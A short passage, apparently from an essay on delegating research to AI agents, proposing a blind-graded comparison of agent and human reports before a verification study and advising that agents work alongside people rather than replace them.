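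It can test how much more to hand over by copying the NeurIPS experiment. Before publishing its verification study, it could give agents the same question and a similar budget, then ask the study's researchers and some outside inspectors to grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. The grades would show whether the agents found the considerations that people found, and perhaps some that people missed. They wouldn't show that either report was right, so even agents that scored well should work alongside people on the next study instead of replacing them.
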